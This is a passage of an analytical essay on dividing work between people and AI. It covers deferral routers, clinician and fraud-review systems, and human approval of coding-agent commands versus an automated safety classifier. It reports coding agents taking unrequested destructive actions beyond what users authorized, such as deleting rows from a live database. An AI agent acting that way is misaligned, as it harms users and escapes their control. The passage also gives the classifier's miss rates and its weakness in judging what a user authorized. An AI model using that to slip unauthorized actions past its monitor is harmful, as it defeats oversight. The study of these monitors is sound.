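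A clerk deciding whether to hand a letter to the AI has to know whether she will misread it, and she won't hand it over if she can't detect her mistake. A manager who sets a cutoff only needs to know how often the clerks are right across many letters, which she can measure. The experiments are good evidence that people are poor at the clerk's task. They provide much less evidence about the manager's task, because no participant set a policy; the researchers did that after measuring the accuracy of 149 people.

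### Information that might help people delegate

Practice alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. In a third study by Fügener and colleagues, half of the 289 participants saw the correct answer, their own answer and the AI's answer after each image. They delegated 12.4% of the images, compared with 12.0% in the other group, and were not measurably more accurate.

Better information about the cases may help people delegate. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to predict other people's incomes and let them delegate individual predictions to an AI. Some participants saw how incomes were distributed across an attribute of the person, and some saw how accurate the AI was for different values of that attribute. Neither kind of information alone significantly improved the team's results, but people who had both did considerably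 better.

Participants delegated less when they learned about the data and more when they learned about the AI. So a change in how often people delegate doesn't show that they are delegating the right cases.

The income experiment counts against the view that people simply can't delegate. But the information that helped its participants resembles what the manager of the document office used when she kept damaged scans away from the clerks. An office that knows how accurate the AI is on each type of case can give clerks that information for every decision or use it to write one rule. A rule takes much less of the clerks' attention, but it leaves out whatever a clerk notices about a particular case.

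### Working from a pile chosen by a router

Unlike the inversion experiment, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people images that an AI had selected for them. Each of the 196 participants classified 20 distorted images, choosing among 16 classes such as airplane, bear and boat. One group received random images. Two other groups received only images that a learned router had assigned to people, and the researchers told only one of them about the router.

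The router followed the method of Raghu and colleagues, using a separate model to predict people's mistakes. The researchers trained that model on recorded answers from Mechanical Turk workers, with one answer per picture. The routing was automatic, since no person chose a cutoff or approved an assignment. The participants then answered live.

People who knew about the router got 84.5% of their pictures right, those who didn't know got 83.7%, and those given random pictures got 67.1%. The router gave people pictures that suited them, as intended, so their higher scores don't mean they got better at the task. The AI would have got only 60% of those pictures right.

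The researchers then calculated that the whole team was 80.0% accurate, compared with 75.8% for the AI alone. Expected accuracy rose by about 24.5 points on the pictures the router passed to people. Since the overall gain was 4.2 points, the router must have passed on about 17% of the pictures.

Hemmer and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they were. Both groups given selected pictures averaged just over 3.6 on a five-point scale, against 3.35 for the group given random pictures. The groups with selected pictures also felt more capable, and the researchers treat this greater confidence in their statistical analysis as a reason for the better performance and satisfaction. That is hard to establish, because people rated their confidence after finishing the pictures. Someone who has just done 20 pictures that suit her will probably have performed well and feel capable, even if her confidence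 didn't improve her performance.

Knowing that an AI had assigned the pictures made no detectable difference to people's performance or satisfaction. But the task took only about ten minutes and didn't affect anyone's career. The researchers expect that people who find meaning in a task may resent an AI that takes some of it away.

The experiment had no group in which people delegated to the AI, and none in which a simple cutoff on the AI's confidence decided who got each picture. So we can't tell whether the learned router did enough better than either method to justify collecting human answers to train it.

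### Clinicians' records and simulated fraud analysts

Trained specialists might know their own limits better than online workers do, but researchers have often used records or simulations instead of live specialists. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image and when to hand the image to a clinician. In one test on a large set of anonymized British mammograms, it reduced false positives by 25%. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that CoDoC needed fewer human readings than workflows in which one or two people read every image, and that its developers also tested it on tuberculosis.

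Google DeepMind describes the settings as hypothetical. The human answers came from existing records, so the results show what would have happened if clinicians had read the images they received the same way they had before. Records of ordinary screening can't show whether radiologists would read more carefully, or expect disease more often, if they saw only the images the AI passed on.

CoDoC's router chooses based on the AI's confidence score, so people should be able to write down what it learns as ranges of that score. A hospital that reviewed those ranges and kept them fixed would have a threshold policy.

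In fraud review, analysts have limited time and some mistakes cost more than others. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built a router for a team of nine analysts. One model estimates whether a transaction is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A third program then assigns all the waiting cases together to minimize the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit.

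Assigning cases together, rather than one at a time, matters when people have different strengths. Suppose Ana reads 95% of handwritten letters and 90% of damaged scans correctly, while Ben reads 90% of the letters and 60% of the scans. There are 100 documents of each type, and each clerk has time for 100 documents. A rule that picks the better reader for each document would send everything to Ana. If she takes the letters and Ben takes the scans, they can expect 155 right answers. If they swap, they can expect 180. A manager can work this out for two clerks and two types of document, but would need software for nine analysts and thousands of varied alerts.

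Alves and colleagues reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average, but their nine analysts were simulated. The researchers lacked suitable human data, so they generated the analysts' answers, with errors that depended on the features of each case. Real analysts also get tired, talk to each other and change their habits. The result supports the method of assigning cases under workload limits, but the 8.4% isn't a forecast of what a bank would save.

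The researchers trained the AI on all the cases, not just its own share, so that it could take over when analysts were away. This would be useful outside the simulation. Their method also needs only one analyst's answer for each past case, which is closer to what a business is likely to have.

### Language models in the manager's role

The AI systems in all these experiments gave a class or a score for one narrow task. A language model can do the manager's job more directly, because it can be given descriptions of two workers and asked which should get the task. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, gave this job to 800 people and 21 language models. For each hypothetical project, they stated the expected accuracy of a human worker and an AI worker, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with her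 other work. Nobody carried out the projects or had to estimate the workers' accuracy, the step at which people had failed in the image experiments.

People were willing to give up some accuracy for the worker's enjoyment. In the first experiment, with 200 participants, about 35 points of enjoyment on a 100-point scale made up for a ten-point advantage in accuracy. In the second, with 600 participants, the figure was about 30 points when the stakes were low and 61 when they were high. People also gave more weight to sparing a worker a task she would dislike than to giving her one she would enjoy.

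Most of the models also took enjoyment into account, but they differed widely from each other and from people. When the stakes were low, 17 of the 21 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. When the stakes were high, 19 gave accuracy more weight than people did, and three of those, including GPT-6.1-Sol, always chose the more accurate worker.

An office that lets a language model assign its work therefore adopts that model's balance between accuracy and staff enjoyment, and the balance may shift when the office changes models. A manager could state her own balance in advance by adjusting the cost c in the formula for the best allocation, lowering it for work that people like and raising it for work they dislike.

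People may also misjudge how well they have delegated. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI before a work session were much more confident in the output afterwards (a correlation of 0.68), but graders found their output no more complete or valid than other people's. If an office asked its staff which tasks they had delegated well, the most positive answers might come from those most comfortable delegating.

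### Can a language model's confidence decide who gets the case?

The best result in the image experiments depended on a score that was low for the right images. It isn't clear that language models can produce such a score, but some recent medical experiments test related abilities.

In *DoC* (2026), a language model followed transcripts of emergency medical conversations and decided at each point whether to commit to a diagnosis or wait for more dialogue. A clinician did the same with 60 transcripts. The model's first diagnosis was right in 45 cases and the clinician's in 41, although the model waited slightly longer. By the end of the conversations, the clinician had 54 right and the model had 48. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol also did better than the clinician early on.

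Knowing when to commit to a diagnosis is close to the skill a router needs, and in this experiment a model was at least as good at it as a trained clinician. But the experiment tested only one clinician, and a difference of four first diagnoses in 60 could easily be chance. The model's only alternative to committing was also to wait, so it never had to decide whether someone else would do better.

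*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* compares medical experts with ConfiDx, a system built on the older model LLaMA-3.1-70B, on 200 patient cases. The experts did better on all four tasks, including recognizing when a diagnosis was uncertain. Experts who had the system's help improved at recognizing uncertainty, but their diagnoses were not substantially more accurate.

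The same test suggests that hospitals could also choose cases for review by whether the system disagrees with the expert. The experts' initial diagnoses were wrong in 38 cases, and the system disagreed with 28 of those. It also disagreed with 14 correct diagnoses. If a hospital had sent only these 42 cases to a second expert, she would have seen 28 of the 38 errors while reviewing about a fifth of all cases. This rule doesn't require a confidence score from the model. It does require an expert to diagnose every case first, so it improves accuracy without saving the first expert any work.

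None of these figures shows how often a current language model is right when it reports 80% confidence. An office that wants to route cases by reported confidence first has to check the model's calibration on its own documents and correct the scores if necessary, as the system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* does.

Even a corrected score may be useless for dividing work. The classifier used by Fügener and colleagues had an average score of 0.769 and got 77 of the 100 images right. If it had given every image a score of 0.77, its scores would have matched its accuracy just as well on average, but no cutoff could have separated the images to leave to the classifier from those to give to people. The 87% was possible because the low scores fell on images where people did better.

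Suppose a language model reports 95% confidence on 900 of the office's 1,000 documents and is right on 88% of those 900. The office can correct the score to 0.88, but all 900 documents would still share it, so a cutoff would send either all of them to the clerks or none. To separate the 108 errors from the correct answers, the office would need a more finely graded score or another signal, such as the type of document or a disagreement between two models.

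## Do people catch the AI's mistakes when it asks for approval?

People in the image experiments often handed the wrong cases to the AI. Approving the AI's proposals looks easier, since people only have to notice when a suggestion is bad. Coding agents are a good test of this because their users may answer dozens of approval requests a day.

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared it with people answering permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

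The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, auto mode's second AI model, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
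| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a person had also checked the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of them (about 5%). If people could instead have overruled the classifier on the 937 commands it blocked, and had approved them as freely as the testers did, only 137 would have stayed blocked. People might check a command more carefully when it comes with a warning, but the study didn't test that.

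The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit may explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have approved commands quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command. Even early in a session, testers approved more than four in five dangerous commands, so shorter sessions wouldn't solve the problem.

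### How far the testers resemble real users

With 1,053 testers, the 13.6% figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It is harder to know whether the testers behaved like people doing their own work.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a developer whose database is at risk may read more carefully than they did. She also knows details that can make a command look wrong, such as which folder holds the only copy of a file. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

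Higher stakes don't seem to be enough to make people careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers about how closely they review an agent's requests. Most were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets, excessive permissions and unsafe commands, but this concern wasn't associated with more careful approval. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits and didn't measure how many bad actions they approved.

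Each tester in Anthropic's study saw only one dangerous command, so the 143 catches could come from a small group of careful people who would catch almost every such command, or from a much larger group who would each catch about one in seven. An office could solve the problem by choosing its reviewers well if a few people are reliably careful, but it would have to change the task if everyone is careless most of the time.

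Anthropic's account also leaves out how often the testers and the classifier blocked safe commands during these sessions. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. Anthropic's earlier measurements make it unlikely that the classifier scored well by blocking too much, but they come from a different version and different work. The account doesn't list the planted commands either. Since all of them were clearly dangerous, they may have been easier for the classifier to judge than the borderline actions that come up in ordinary work.

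The vendor ran the sessions and recorded the answers, which partly protects against biased scoring. But Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and published the results itself. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. He also pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

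### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious meant a severity score of at least 7 out of 10. Anthropic's example of this level is deleting rows from a business's live database. Manual sessions had a higher rate of such actions at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

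Unlike the testers, these users were working on real projects, but they were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic had told users that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, so anyone who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval. Manual sessions could therefore result in more serious harm even if people reviewed well.

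The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe.

Using a model as the grader is another reason for doubt. The model had to decide what the user had really asked for, and Anthropic's classifier makes most of its mistakes on that same judgment.

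### How the classifier decides

Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that users permit through their own narrow rules. Edits to files inside the project folder are also allowed, because developers can review them in version control, which keeps a history of the files.

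Shell commands, web requests and almost everything else go to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. The classifier receives the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, so the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up.

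The classifier first runs a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions that pass go ahead. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews the same material more slowly, reasoning step by step before it decides. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.

Anthropic tried this on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the second look cut these false alarms to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where the agent had tried to do more than the user wanted, the second look raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%, because it cleared some actions that the filter had rightly flagged.

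Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss one or two dangerous ones. Adding the second look would reduce the harmless actions blocked to about 40 but increase the dangerous ones missed to three or four. The second look is worth having if one extra miss does less harm than about 400 false alarms. Anthropic's engineers made this choice in advance for every user, much as the office manager sets a cutoff. Users can change other parts of the policy, including which systems the classifier treats as trusted, what it blocks and which exceptions it makes.

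The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the cases were collected because an employee refused the action, so people reviewing their own work do sometimes catch the agent's mistakes. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It recommends the mode for people who would otherwise turn off the checks, and for work where careful approval isn't worth the effort.

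Auto mode has since spread well beyond those users. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the default on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. It treated a general request to tidy something up as permission for a specific destructive step, or approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

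### Ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this weakness directly. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 instructions for routine maintenance: deleting old branches (parallel versions of a program's code), canceling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The user's aim is always clear, but many instructions don't specify the exact targets. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job" for a certain ticket when other people have jobs with very similar names. The researchers decided in advance which items each instruction authorized.

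The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0%. The fixed allowances let 51 through before the classifier could evaluate them. The classifier evaluated the other 91 unauthorized actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorized actions it evaluated (31.9%).

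The same agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely with no permission checks and 32.8% with auto mode. When the instruction involved a shared or live system, the share of unauthorized actions that the classifier missed fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of legitimate actions that it blocked rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

| Test of the classifier | Unauthorized or dangerous actions tested | Missed | Safe actions blocked |
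|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 from employees' sessions | 17% | 0.4%, on separate traffic |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026, all actions | 142 on AmPermBench | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026, actions the classifier judged | 91 on AmPermBench | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 1,053 planted, clearly dangerous | 11% | not reported |

These rates don't contradict each other. Ji and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test and say its results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, which happens less often in real work. They also tested the April 2026 version, and Anthropic says it has since given the classifier more information about the project it is protecting. We therefore can't use the fall from 81% in April to 11% in August to measure how much the classifier improved.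 An AI model labeled the actions in AmPermBench too, although a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

The benchmark included no human reviewers, though a user should have the greatest advantage over the classifier when instructions are ambiguous. Someone who asks an agent to cancel her job usually knows which job is hers, while the classifier has to infer it from a few messages. The testers in the August study couldn't use this kind of knowledge, because they weren't working on their own projects and the planted commands were dangerous whatever the user had meant. So neither test covers the situation where human approval is most likely to be worth the effort, when a person who knows her own project reviews a command that may not be what she asked for.

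Ji and colleagues suggest that the program could ask for confirmation instead of refusing when an action is risky but the user may have authorized it. People would then get far fewer requests, mostly ones they are well placed to answer. None of these studies tested whether people would answer them well.

### Approving a plan or a single action

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask for approval before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

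*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a similar difference. Among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. People who are careful with one kind of review can evidently be careless with another, so careless users don't fully explain the low rejection rate for permission requests.

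Permission requests also give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about coding agents and links 105 of them to problems with user review. In 80 reports, users had turned off the prompts altogether, often because they faced hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same command can have different effects in different projects, so its text alone may not be enough for a person or a program to judge it. A plan, by contrast, describes the work in ordinary language, so a developer can compare it with what she wanted.

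This suggests people might do better approving a policy once than approving every case under it. In the document office, a clerk who gives ten seconds to each of 1,000 proposals spends nearly three hours on them. In the same time, a manager could study 100 sample documents for 90 seconds each and still have a quarter of an hour to think about the rule. If the rule gives the wrong result for one document in twenty, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one error.

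But a rejection rate doesn't show how many mistakes people catch. Most permission requests are probably for harmless commands, so a perfectly attentive user might also reject only 3% of them. People may also reject plans that have no mistakes, because they want a different design or forgot to mention something. To compare the two kinds of approval, researchers would have to plant known mistakes in plans, as the vendor did in permission prompts.

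Timing could explain part of the difference too. A plan comes at the start of a task, when the user is still thinking about what she wants, while permission requests interrupt her later. Users who ask for a plan may also be the ones who most want to check the work.

A plan covers one task, and the user can soon see how it turned out, but an allocation policy covers cases that nobody has seen yet. If the person approving a policy misses a mistake, it affects every case of that kind until someone notices. People aren't always careful when they approve standing rules. Many Claude Code users, for example, have written permission rules that allow almost any command.

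### Call workers and a faulty risk score

People did much better in a real office where the AI's advice was sometimes wrong. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect need an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that turned hundreds of items from public records into a risk score between 1 and 20. If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or higher, it marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

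A technical fault made the tool calculate some of its inputs wrongly, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. They studied 11,802 cases, leaving out those already settled by law or an open investigation.

The workers took the tool's scores into account. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that a correct score would have marked as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. But they often didn't follow scores that were wrong. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others.

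The outcomes suggest that these were good decisions. When workers sent a case with a falsely low score in that range for investigation, the agency offered the family services more than half the time. It did so in 15% of the other investigated cases in the same range. This comparison leaves out the calls that workers turned down, since nobody visited those families.

Workers were less good at dismissing false alarms. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake, so they were somewhat more skeptical of the mistaken labels. Below the highest scores, they showed no such clear pattern when a score was too high. Some of these investigations may have been right anyway, because the score was only one of the things workers had to consider. Workers also couldn't have noticed every mismatch between the two scores, because some arose when information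 about a case changed later.

The call workers had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the family's records, which still had the correct information when the tool had misread it. A tester saw a command and had much less to compare it with. The call workers also had time to look into a case, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who had always worked with the score would do as well.

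How often people normally say yes may also have mattered. Call workers investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool arrived, so both answers were normal and each case needed a decision. A Claude Code user approves nearly every request, so a dangerous one looks like another interruption to clear. The stakes may have mattered too, since a wrong answer at the hotline could leave a child in danger, while one in the test environment had no consequences.

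De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past records and couldn't vary one condition at a time, so we can't tell which of these advantages made the difference. The tool also gave no reasons for its scores, which may have pushed workers to check the records themselves. Explanations might have made them less likely to check, or might have exposed the fault sooner.

If an office wants a person to approve the AI's suggestions, it seems sensible to copy the hotline's conditions as far as possible. A clerk could see the scanned letter next to the AI's reading, have access to the older paper files, and get few enough suggestions to think about each one. Working this way takes time, and if she has to study every letter to check the AI, she could read the letters herself instead.

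### Approving an allocation

Very little of this evidence is about approving allocations. Someone approving an action has to judge what it will do, whereas someone approving an allocation has to judge whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. A clerk could be excellent at spotting a misread house number and still not know whether the AI or the handwriting desk would do better on the next letter.

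The hotline comes closest to a test of whether people can check a proposed allocation, because its workers decided which calls got an investigator's time. But the tool estimated the danger to the child rather than whether a person or a program would judge the case better, and workers could check its estimate against facts about the family. A clerk checking a proposed allocation must judge her own chance of error, which people in the image experiments did badly on hard images.

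The rates from these studies can show how much the benefit of asking for approval depends on how often a clerk refuses the AI's proposals. Suppose the AI wrongly proposes to keep all 240 handwritten documents, when clerks would get 30 more of them right. A clerk who refused 13.6% of the proposals, the rate at which testers blocked dangerous commands, would do about 33 documents herself and gain about four correct answers. If she refused 43%, the rate at which call workers turned down cases wrongly marked as mandatory, she would gain about 13. A manager who noticed the pattern and sent all the handwriting to clerks would gain all 30 with one decision. Neither refusal rate comes from a task like this one, so the true rate could be lower or higher than both.

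An experiment could measure this fairly easily. Researchers would first test the clerks and the AI separately on the same documents to learn who did better on each type. The AI would then propose who should read each document, with some proposals deliberately wrong, and the researchers would count how many good and bad proposals the clerks rejected. Another group would see the same allocation as a single written rule, with a sample of documents to try it on. Comparing the groups would show whether people are better at approving a policy than at approving its results one at a time.

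## Who should decide when there is no time to ask?

The three designs require people's time at different points. With a threshold policy, the manager spends hours testing the clerks and the AI before the work starts. Software then applies her cutoff almost instantly, and clerks spend time only on the documents below it. With proposal and approval, somebody has to take the time to check a proposal carefully for every document, including those the AI reads correctly. With automatic routing, each assignment requires only computation, although the developers may have needed many hours of people's answers to train the router.

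### An approval queue

Suppose the AI in the document office makes 100 proposals an hour and a clerk takes 45 seconds to check each one. One clerk can check only 80 an hour, so the queue grows by 20 every hour. After an eight-hour day, 160 proposals are waiting, which is another two hours of work.

Cutting each check to 36 seconds would let the clerk keep up only if proposals arrived at perfectly even intervals. Letters come in bursts, and the clerk can't use the idle time between them to get ahead. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where arrivals and check lengths both vary at random, the average wait in the long run is about 20 minutes if checks average 35 seconds, and two and a half minutes if they average 30. To answer promptly, the clerk has to rush every check, and her attention may already be falling after many proposals, as the testers' did in Anthropic's study.

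Adding a second clerk or sending clerks fewer documents would solve the problem. With the cutoff of 0.80, clerks get 40 of every 100 documents, which takes 30 minutes an hour if reading a document takes as long as checking a proposal. If the AI keeps the damaged scans, clerks get 24 documents and need 18 minutes an hour.

### Busy offices and emergencies

The office has too many letters, but any single letter can wait, so the manager can hire more staff, set a cutoff or check only a sample. None of these helps in an emergency, when an answer is useless after a few seconds. Inagaki describes a cockpit system that warns pilots of a midair collision and tells them to climb or descend. They should begin the maneuver within five seconds, and a larger crew wouldn't give them more time.

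The formula for the best allocation can include both situations. If w is the expected cost of waiting for a person, she should get the case when

q(x) − c − w > p(x).

In a busy office, w is small at first and grows with the queue, so a manager can bring it down. In an emergency, w is large from the start, and the person's chance of being right, q(x), falls because she has to decide in a rush.

The main problem with coding agents is that they make too many permission requests, but sometimes nobody is there to answer. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and return finished code for review by morning. If an agent asked for permission at 2 a.m., it would have to wait until somebody woke up. The company would lose a night's work, but probably nothing worse would happen.

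### The claim of 25% more code changes

Anthropic also reports that, among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, people who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for inclusion in a project). Some increase is plausible, since an agent that doesn't stop for permission can finish long tasks sooner. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and auto mode was still optional on both plans when it published the figure, so the people using it, or their employers, had chosen it.

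Suppose half of a company's developers ship ten pull requests a week each and the other half ship eight. The faster developers see more permission prompts, so they have more reason to switch to auto mode. If they all do and nobody else does, auto mode users will ship 25% more than their colleagues even if the mode has no effect. The same could happen between companies, because one that turns on auto mode for everybody may already have invested more in coding agents. Differences in who uses auto mode, and for what, could also hide part of a real gain, for example if people mainly chose it for long tasks that produce few pull requests.

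Anthropic could test the effect by turning auto mode on for randomly chosen teams. The August 2026 change of default reached the Team plan before the Enterprise plan, which offered a weaker test. If output then rose more on the Team plan, that would be better evidence than comparing people who chose different modes.

More pull requests also mean more work for reviewers. Adobe's engineers, for example, receive finished pull requests from an agent that runs in auto mode. If 25% more arrive and each takes as long to review as before, the reviewers need 25% more time. A developer may prefer checking a finished change to checking dozens of commands, but the 25% figure doesn't include the time that review takes.

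### Experiments on who switches control

Human-factors researchers have studied the related question of who decides when control passes between an operator and a machine. In *adaptive automation* the machine decides, and in *adaptable automation* the operator does. *What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) gives an aircraft autopilot as an example of adaptable automation, because the pilot can adjust the level of automation at any time.

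Even when a machine switches control, its designers can set the criteria by writing a rule such as "if the operator's workload falls below this value, give the task back to her". That is a threshold policy in the sense used here, applied to moments instead of documents.

Switching by hand lets operators use what they know about their own plans and tiredness, but it also gives them another decision to make. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested how much that extra decision matters. Students did three tasks modeled on a pilot's work: watching gauges for faults, keeping two fuel tanks at the right level, and using a joystick to hold a moving circle on a target. Only the joystick task could switch between manual and automatic.

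In the first experiment, a computer estimated how engaged each student was by dividing the strength of their fast beta brain waves by that of the slower alpha and theta waves. It turned automation of the joystick task on and off to keep this ratio near the student's normal level. In the second experiment, other students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation. Each experiment had 40 students, and the researchers analyzed the results of 36.

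Half of the students in each experiment were controls. Each control had the same switches at the same times as a student in the other half, but could not influence them. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of controlling the automation from the effect of having it.

| What controlled the switches | Reported workload | Joystick error | Fuel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's brain waves | 58.6 | 29.8 | 160 |
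| Schedule copied from the brain-wave group | 63.3 | 28.1 | 146 |
| The student's key presses | 73.5 | 33.6 | 183 |
| Schedule copied from the key-press group | 60.5 | 27.2 | 128 |

Students who pressed the key reported a higher workload than their controls and managed the fuel less well. Their workload was also higher than that of the students whose brain waves controlled the switches, but there was no measurable difference between the two groups' performance on the three tasks. The journal version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), also reports that the brain-wave group was more aware of the instrument readings.

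The extra workload seems to come from having to decide when to switch. All three groups that didn't have to decide reported similar workloads, including the two whose switches had nothing to do with their own state. There is much less evidence that using brain waves improved the timing of the switches. The main sign was that students inclined to trust automation too much remembered the instruments better when their own brain waves controlled the switching.

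Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, also found little benefit from carefully choosing when to change the level of automation. They compared two groups of people supervising several aircraft. The level changed with performance in one group and with elapsed time in the other, and the groups didn't perform significantly differently. If this holds elsewhere, a simple rule or timetable might relieve an operator about as well as a system that monitors her.

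The key-press system was awkward to control because each press turned on automation for only ten seconds. Most students used automation for only about 7% of the time. Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that ten seconds may have been the wrong length. They also compared people from two separate experiments rather than randomly assigning them to the brain-wave or key-press system. Students who pressed the key more often had worse joystick scores, but they may have pressed it because they were already struggling.

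### Suggestions and overrides

The machine can suggest a switch in control and leave the decision to the operator, or it can make the switch itself. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) compared these two arrangements in a simulated air traffic control task with 40 participants who had no experience of the work. They also watched a gauge, and the computer used their performance on it to judge their workload and decide when to suggest or impose a switch. Each person worked once with suggestions and once with imposed switches. The automation helped some participants gather information and others analyze it, make decisions or carry them out. A control group had no automation.

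During the automated periods, people did better at air traffic control when the computer had suggested the change rather than imposed it. Clamann had expected the extra work of answering suggestions to hurt performance when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no sign that it did.

This is one of the few direct tests of people approving a change in who does the work, and it is evidence against the view that the drawbacks of asking always outweigh the benefits. But people may have accepted suggestions at convenient moments and refused the others, in which case the automated periods in the suggestion condition were easier to begin with. Better scores during those periods also don't show that performance improved over the whole session.

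*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (Li, Sarter and colleagues, 2013) tested a simulated robotic arm in which the machine chose the level of automation by default, and operators could override it when they felt the need and had time. The researchers compared this mixed system with fixed levels, with a machine that always chose, and with operators who always chose. The mixed system improved performance and reduced workload in routine situations, and operators preferred it to the fixed levels and to the machine that always chose.

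However, Li and colleagues attribute most of the gain to operators' excessive use of high levels of automation. A designer could get much of that benefit by automating more, which may work well in routine conditions but leave the operator less prepared when the automation fails. The result therefore doesn't show that the override helped people choose better.

### A robot that changes speed

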